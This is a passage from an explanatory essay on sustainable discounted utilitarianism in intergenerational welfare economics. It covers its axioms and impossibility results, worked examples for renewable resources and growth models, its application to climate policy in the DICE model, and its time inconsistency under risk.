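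Weak Pareto fails only when the gains shrink towards zero, because adding the same amount to every utility in a stream raises its SDU welfare by exactly that amount. Some failure of this sort is also hard to avoid. In *Inequality averse criteria for evaluating infinite utility streams*, Alcantud (2010) proved that numerical welfare functions cannot combine Weak Pareto with Hammond Equity or with variants such as the Pigou-Dalton principle. This result depends on which utility levels are possible. According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), Alcantud and García-Sanz found a function that satisfies both Hammond Equity and Weak Pareto when the levels are whole numbers. With whole numbers, a stream can't decline for ever, and any gain is at least 1.

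SDU welfare can also stay the same when a generation that is worse off than the long-run future gains. With δ at 0.6, the stream (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, …) has a tail with welfare 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. The present generation's 0.5 is above that, so raising it to 0.6 does not increase welfare, even though every generation after the next has 0.6. Under the discontinuous function that Dubey and colleagues built, this gain does increase welfare. Their function satisfies a condition they call Liminf-Restricted Dominance, under which an improvement counts whenever it starts from a level below the limit inferior.

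### A conflict between two generations

SDU has to violate Independent Present, because satisfying that condition would turn it into DU. Asheim and colleagues illustrate the violation with two pairs of streams. The numbers below use linear utility and δ = 0.6.

| Stream | SDU | DU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 5, 5, …) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (2, 2, 5, 5, …) | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| (1, 4, 2, 2, …) | 1.6 | 2.08 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, …) | 2 | 2 |

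In both pairs, the present generation gives up 1 so that the next one gains 2. Under DU, this sacrifice raises welfare in both cases. Under SDU, it raises welfare when later generations have 5 but lowers it when they have 2. The SDU ranking reverses when later generations have about 3.67. The welfare difference between the two streams shrinks to zero at that level, so the ranking doesn't jump.

In the first pair, the sacrifice helps a generation that is still poorer than everyone after it, while in the second, the worst-off generation sacrifices to benefit the best-off one. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden cautiously suggest that ethical intuition might support treating the two cases differently. Geoffrey Heal had already called the condition "restrictive" and "surely not innocent" in 2005.

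There is a good case for keeping the axiom. Later generations are equally well off in both streams being compared, so they have no stake in the choice, and it's odd that their level of wellbeing should decide it. Giving up the axiom also makes decisions harder, because to settle a conflict between ourselves and our children, we would need to know how well off people will be long after both are dead.

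One can also object to the sacrifice in the second pair without giving up Independent Present. DU with square-root utility, which satisfies the axiom, rejects the sacrifice in both pairs because it gives the first two generations a combined 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 if they have 1 and 4, and about 2.26 if they have 2 each. Only people who think it matters how a generation compares with others, as well as how well off it is, need the reversal.

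*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives separability instead of assuming it. It obtains an additively separable welfare function from two weak dominance conditions, one over risky states and one over individuals, without assuming expected utility theory. The argument needs risk, which Koopmans's framework leaves out, so it doesn't refute SDU as a ranking of futures without risk. But it gives separability support beyond its convenience.

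SDU still satisfies the condition among streams in which well-being never falls. It coincides with DU on these streams, so the ranking of two that differ only in the first two generations doesn't depend on their shared tail. Both streams in the first pair are of this kind, but in the second pair, well-being in (1, 4, 2, 2, …) falls from 4 to 2.

### The impossibility theorem

Readers could disagree about the example, and much of the case against Independent Present therefore depends on Theorem 2. According to Theorem 2, no ranking satisfies Restricted Continuity, Independent Future, Monotonicity, HEF, Independent Present and weak sensitivity together. Weak sensitivity requires only that the present generation's well-being matter in at least one comparison.

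Suppose such a comparison exists between the levels 10 and 2. By Monotonicity, 10 must be better. Independent Present and Independent Future together imply that the ranking of present levels doesn't depend on the tail, so 10 is better than 2 whatever follows. In particular, (10, 2, 2, …) is strictly better than (2, 2, 2, …), which HEF and continuity rule out. The proof doesn't use completeness or transitivity, so leaving some streams unranked doesn't avoid the contradiction.

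Dropping a single condition can make the others compatible. DU satisfies every condition except HEF, and SDU satisfies every condition except Independent Present. Ranking streams by the smaller of the first two generations' levels violates only Independent Future, and ranking them by the limit inferior violates only weak sensitivity. Ranking them by the limit inferior and using DU to break ties violates only continuity. This ranking is complete and satisfies Strong Pareto, but it places a stream with a million generations at 0 and all later ones at 3.01 above a stream with every generation at 3.

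It is less clear whether the impossibility depends on Monotonicity. The 2012 article offers the limit inferior minus the present generation's level as a ranking that violates only Monotonicity, but it also violates Independent Future. It ranks (0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 0, …) equally, but ranks the first stream's tail, (0, 0, …), above the second's, (1, 0, 0, …). The impossibility still holds, but this example doesn't show that Monotonicity is needed for it.

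Proposition 11 applies even if one rejects HEF. It states that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy Restricted Continuity, Independent Future, Monotonicity, Independent Present and both of Chichilnisky's conditions. If the future is not a dictator, the present generation matters in some comparison. Koopmans's argument then leads to DU, which makes the present a dictator.

One could also blame a condition other than Independent Present for this. Chichilnisky's criterion satisfies Independent Present, since two streams with the same tail have the same long-run term and only their discounted sums can affect how they are ranked. It also satisfies Strong Pareto, which *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* includes in its definition of a sustainable preference, but it violates Independent Future.

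Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, argued against stationarity, the main ingredient of that condition. They had circulated an earlier version as *The necessity of time inconsistency for intergenerational equity*. If the present always has some share of the ranking's sensitivity, stationarity gives the next generation a similar share of what remains, and so on, until very little is left for the distant future. SDU avoids the problem because a better-off present has no share. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to keep Independent Present and give up stationarity, and to accept that later generations may want to revise the plans they inherit.

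## What the criterion recommends for resources, growth and climate

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden test their own functions on an economy that lives off a renewable resource, such as a forest or a fishery.

### A renewable resource

Each generation inherits a stock that grows during the generation's lifetime, harvests part of it and leaves the rest. People benefit from the harvest and from the stock itself, since a forest supplies timber when cut and clean water while it stands. If every generation passes on as much as it inherited, well-being is constant. The green golden rule is the stock that makes this constant level as high as possible. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) used the name in *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule*.

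By Proposition 12, if the economy starts at or above the green golden rule, a sustainable recursive function never selects a path on which the stock falls below it, though DU can. For an example with numbers that are not from the article, suppose that a stock of k grows to 2√k, and that a generation that harvests c has well-being c + k/4. Keeping the stock constant allows a harvest of 2√k − k, so well-being is 2√k − 3k/4. This is highest at the green golden rule, k = 16/9 (about 1.78), where well-being is 4/3.

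With δ at 0.8 and utility equal to well-being, the best policy under DU leads to a stock of 1, where well-being is 5/4. Leaving one more unit in the stock reduces this generation's well-being by 1 and raises the next one's by 1/√k + 1/4. Under DU, that gain must be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 to justify the loss, which is true only for stocks up to 1. If a society has the green golden rule stock, the best policy under DU is therefore to cut it to 1 at once. The present generation then has well-being of 2.11, and every later generation has 1.25 instead of 1.33. This stream has welfare 1.42 under DU but only 1.25 under SDU, while keeping the stock unchanged gives welfare of 1.33 under both.

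SDU never selects depletion here. No feasible stream can keep well-being above 4/3 by a fixed margin forever, because the surplus would have to come from running down a finite stock. Welfare never exceeds the lowest level to which utilities keep returning, so it can't exceed 4/3 at any date. Staying at the green golden rule achieves 4/3, so the optimum must start with welfare of 4/3 and keep it. A generation with less than 4/3 would be worse off than its tail and would pull welfare below 4/3, so every generation must have at least 4/3. Below a stock of 16/9, each generation could manage this only by shrinking the stock, and by more each time, until nothing was left.

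SDU forbids a rich society to degrade the forest, but once somebody has degraded it, SDU doesn't require anyone to restore it to the green golden rule. If a generation inherits a depleted stock of 0.64, both SDU and DU recommend that it rebuild the stock to 1 and that later generations keep it there. If the inherited stock is 1.44, SDU recommends keeping it at 1.44.

When the stock is above the green golden rule level, SDU is also indifferent to waste. With a stock of 4, the first generation could have 3.22 and leave 16/9 behind. If it destroyed its surplus and had only 4/3, welfare would be the same.

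### Why Chichilnisky's criterion often has no optimum

Chichilnisky compared the optima of her criterion with those of discounted utilitarianism (DU) in a renewable-resource economy. But with a constant discount factor, her criterion often has no optimum. In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim (2016) writes her criterion as (1−γ) times DU welfare plus γ times the utility that the stream approaches in the long run, with γ between 0 and 1.

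Suppose the stock in the example is 1 and γ is 0.5. One generation can restore the green golden rule by accepting well-being of 0.47, and everyone after it then has 4/3. If the present generation does this, the stream's score is 1.247. If the generation ten places later does it, the score is 1.287, because the discounted loss is smaller and the long run is just as good. The score keeps rising towards 1.292 as the restoration is postponed, so no date is best. If nobody ever restores the stock, the score is only 1.25.

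The same difficulty arises in standard growth models. Asheim and Ivar Ekeland therefore studied what happens if every generation has Chichilnisky's preferences and makes its own choice, knowing that its successors will do the same. Asheim reports the equilibrium they find plausible. If the discount rate is 2 per cent and the far future gets half the weight (γ = 0.5), well-being rises if the return on capital is above 2 per cent and stays constant if the return is between 1 and 2 per cent. It still falls if the return is below 1 per cent, as happens in an economy with a lot of capital.

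### Growth with and without an exhaustible resource

In 2010, Asheim and Mitra applied SDU to models of economic growth. In the simplest, the Ramsey model, the economy has one kind of capital, and the return on it falls towards zero as it accumulates. Each generation divides output between consumption and investment. If capital is scarce, so that δ(1+r) is above 1, consumption rises along the DU path and SDU selects the same path. If capital is plentiful, under DU each generation consumes part of it, while SDU keeps consumption constant.

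For example, suppose that output after replacing worn-out capital is √k, where k is capital, and that δ is 0.8. The return on capital equals the threshold of 25 per cent per generation when capital is 4. An economy with capital of 9 can consume 3 for ever, and SDU selects this constant path. Under DU, consumption starts above 3 and falls towards 2.

SDU welfare is the smaller of (1−δ)u + δw and w. For any higher discount factor δ′ below 1, (1−δ′)u + δ′w lies between those two numbers, so SDU welfare is never greater than DU welfare calculated with δ′. When capital is plentiful, constant consumption is optimal under DU for some such δ′, so no feasible stream has higher SDU welfare than the constant one.

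In the Dasgupta-Heal-Solow model, which has a finite resource, DU drives consumption towards zero. SDU instead selects the stream with the highest DU welfare among those in which consumption never falls. If the economy starts with little capital relative to its resource, consumption may rise for a while, after which it stays at the highest level that the remaining stocks can support for ever. Otherwise it is constant from the start.

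Growth is worthwhile if a sacrifice now would raise consumption enough for every later generation. When δ is 0.8, giving up one unit must raise each later generation's consumption by more than (1−δ)/δ = 0.25 units. The same test applies in the two earlier economies. It compares the present with the whole future, whereas discounted utilitarianism (DU) can favour a small gain now even if it causes a permanent loss later.

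Asheim used these models to compare several criteria. He first set the criteria's parameters so that they all recommended the same growth rate in an economy with a constant return on capital, then changed the economy. He wanted a criterion to select one stream that later generations would follow, to waste nothing, to adjust growth to productivity, and never to leave later generations worse off than the present. SDU met these requirements in every case, as did rank-discounting and Guillermo Calvo's criterion of maximising the lowest DU welfare of any generation.

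Discounted utilitarianism (DU) failed only on the last requirement, when productivity was low or the resource mattered. John Roemer proposed maximising present well-being subject to growth at a fixed rate for ever, but this failed in the Ramsey model because such growth is impossible there. Undiscounted utilitarianism may have no optimum, because saving more keeps looking better. In a version of the Ramsey model where capital receives 30 per cent of output, it has an optimum only if the elasticity of marginal utility is above 3.3, whereas economists often use 2.

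SDU unsurprisingly meets the last requirement, given how it treats a present generation that is better off than future ones. It is more impressive that SDU always selects a stream without ruling out growth. But these models assume a constant population and no risk, and population change and risk both matter a great deal for climate policy.

### Climate policy in the DICE model

In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, Dietz and Asheim (2012) applied SDU to the 2007 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming reduces output. Cutting emissions is costly now and reduces damage later. The model runs in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2395, and Dietz and Asheim assumed that consumption stays constant after that.

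Population changes over time, so they weighted each period's utility per person by the number of people alive. The effective discount factor is then the share of the total discounted population that lives after the present period. If the discount factor is 0.8 per period and population doubles once, immediately after the present period, the effective factor is 8/9, or about 0.89. SDU still compares the utility of an average person today with the welfare of the future, so a larger future population does not by itself make the future count as better off.

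Without climate damage, DICE projects that consumption per person will rise from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and over $80,000 in 2205. SDU and DU can disagree only if consumption falls at some point, so the comparison between them depends heavily on how uncertainty is treated.

Dietz and Asheim treated eight parameters as uncertain: productivity growth, the eventual size of the population, the rate at which production becomes less carbon-intensive, fossil fuel reserves, the price of a technology that eliminates emissions, the ocean's uptake of carbon, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), and the damage from high temperatures. They gave climate sensitivity a 3 per cent chance of being at least 6.3°C, compared with about 0.1 per cent in Nordhaus's analysis. They also made damage rise more steeply, so that in their more pessimistic draws 6°C of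 warming was enough to halve output, compared with about 18°C in Nordhaus's version.

They ran 1,000 random draws with a utility discount rate of 2 per cent a year and a coefficient of aversion to risk and inequality of 2. They measured welfare by stationary equivalent consumption, the constant level of consumption per person that would be as good as the projected stream. The table shows the percentage by which each of two limits on the concentration of carbon dioxide changes this level, compared with business as usual.

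| Limit, relative to pre-industrial level | Criterion | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (560 parts per million) | SDU | −0.13 | 4.70 | 0.72 |
| 2 times (560 parts per million) | DU | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 times (420 parts per million) | SDU | −1.69 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 times (420 parts per million) | DU | −1.70 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The gain from the looser limit is more than twenty times as large under SDU as under DU, and the stricter limit produces a gain instead of a loss. But the SDU means are above the 95th percentiles, so they depend on large gains in fewer than 5 per cent of the draws. For the looser limit, the gain is at most 0.72 per cent in at least 95 per cent of draws, so the other draws must average a gain of at least 80 per cent to bring the mean up to 4.70 per cent.

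In those few draws, climate damage makes later generations poorer than earlier ones. SDU then gives no weight to the richer generations, so welfare under business as usual drops to roughly the level of the impoverished far future, and preventing the collapse has enormous value. DU gives the collapse much less weight. With a discount rate of 2 per cent a year and a constant population, the period beyond 200 years gets about 2 per cent of the total weight.

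The SDU figures therefore depend heavily on the probability of extreme warming, the damage it would do, and the assumption that consumption stays at its 2395 level for ever. If every parameter took its expected value, the economy would keep growing and SDU would give the same answer as DU. The assumption about 2395 also excludes extinction, which would reduce SDU welfare to the lowest possible level.

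When Dietz and Asheim raised the discount rate to as much as 5 per cent, both limits remained worthwhile under SDU but became harmful under DU. At a rate of zero, the two criteria agreed because both depended only on the final constant level of consumption. SDU can therefore justify substantial cuts without the near-zero discount rate of the 2007 Stern Review. Critics said that applying such a rate to all investment would require very large sacrifices for the benefit of richer descendants.

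Dietz and Asheim also searched for the best policy under each criterion, using 250 draws. SDU required percentage cuts in emissions at least as large as DU's in every period, and considerably larger from the middle of this century. Even so, annual emissions rose for at least a hundred years under both. These results reflect the climate economics of their time. The concentration of carbon dioxide has since passed 420 parts per million, so it already exceeds the stricter limit.

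### Later climate studies

*Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) applies Chichilnisky's criterion in the DICE climate model, using utility in 2200 to stand for the infinite future. Warming reached about 3.5°C in 2195 under ordinary DU and peaked at about 2.6°C without discounting. A weight of 1/60 on the final period gave the same result as DU, and the optimal policy didn't change much until the weight on the discounted sum fell to around 10⁻¹⁰. When that weight was 10⁻¹¹, the optimal policy was to end emissions in 2015.

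At one ten-billionth, the model's policy cut emissions by only 5 per cent in 2015, compared with 16 per cent under DU, and by 100 per cent in 2105. This looks like the endless postponement described above, except that the finite horizon means some generation must eventually act. Botzen and colleagues prefer undiscounted utilitarianism partly because generations in the middle do badly under such a policy.

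Their most extreme runs are hard to trust, though. When only utility in 2200 counted, output in 2195 was $322 trillion, compared with $781 trillion under DU. Under the study's damage formula, 3.5°C of warming reduces output by only about 3 per cent. A policy that really maximised utility in 2200 should not leave people then so much poorer.

Botzen and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Richard Tol, who combined DU with extra weight on the worst-off generation. The study recommended stricter policy than DU only under extreme assumptions, including a high probability of falling utility and very high climate damage. As with SDU, this is because the present generation is the worst off if growth outpaces damage. *Accounting for inequality aversion can justify the 2°C goal*, by Rogna and Vogt (2021), is more favourable to strict policy, as its title indicates.

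Models that use world averages probably understate how much difference SDU makes. Dietz and Asheim expected a much larger effect in models that separate groups of people, because farmers in marginal parts of Africa or people on low-lying Asian coasts may become poorer while the world as a whole grows richer.

### How risk makes SDU inconsistent over time

SDU ranks streams that are certain, so Dietz and Asheim had to decide how to apply it to a gamble. They calculated the welfare of each possible stream and then took the average. They could instead have averaged each generation's utility first and then applied SDU to the resulting stream. The order matters under SDU, though not under DU. Suppose the present has utility 1, the future will have 5 or 0 with equal probability, and δ is 0.5. The possible streams have welfare 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Averaging utilities first gives the future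 2.5 and the stream a welfare of 1.75, which is higher because the averaged stream no longer includes a future worse off than the present.

Dietz and Asheim defend their order by arguing that different people will exist in different futures. Nobody born in a ruined world had a chance of living in the prosperous one, so an average of the two utilities does not describe anyone's prospects. This seems right for distant generations, but less so for people already alive, who face the risk themselves. Dietz and Asheim leave such people aside, although the ten-year periods in DICE are much shorter than a lifetime.

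Their method has a serious drawback, which they illustrate with two policies. Policy A gives utility 1 in every period. Policy B gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, and then either 5 for ever or 0 for ever, with equal probability. With δ at 0.5, policy A always has welfare 1. If B leads to 5, its welfare is 1.5 measured from period 0, 2 from period 1 and 3 from period 2. If it leads to 0, its welfare is 0 from every period. B's average welfare is therefore 0.75 from period 0, 1 from period 1 and 1.5 from period 2.

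So the present generation prefers A and the generation two periods later prefers B, even though nobody has learned anything new. If B turns out badly, the utility of 1 in the early periods gets no weight, because those generations are better off than the future. By period 2 most of that loss is in the past, and B looks better. Continuing to count the loss would restore consistency, but choices would then depend on the utilities of people who are already dead. Dietz and Asheim find that possibly unattractive and accept the inconsistency.

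This concession is significant because one of SDU's advantages over rank-discounting and Chichilnisky's criterion was that later generations would have no reason to revise the plans they inherit. In the example, a cautious generation that uses SDU can expect its successors to take the gamble it refused, even though they use the same criterion.
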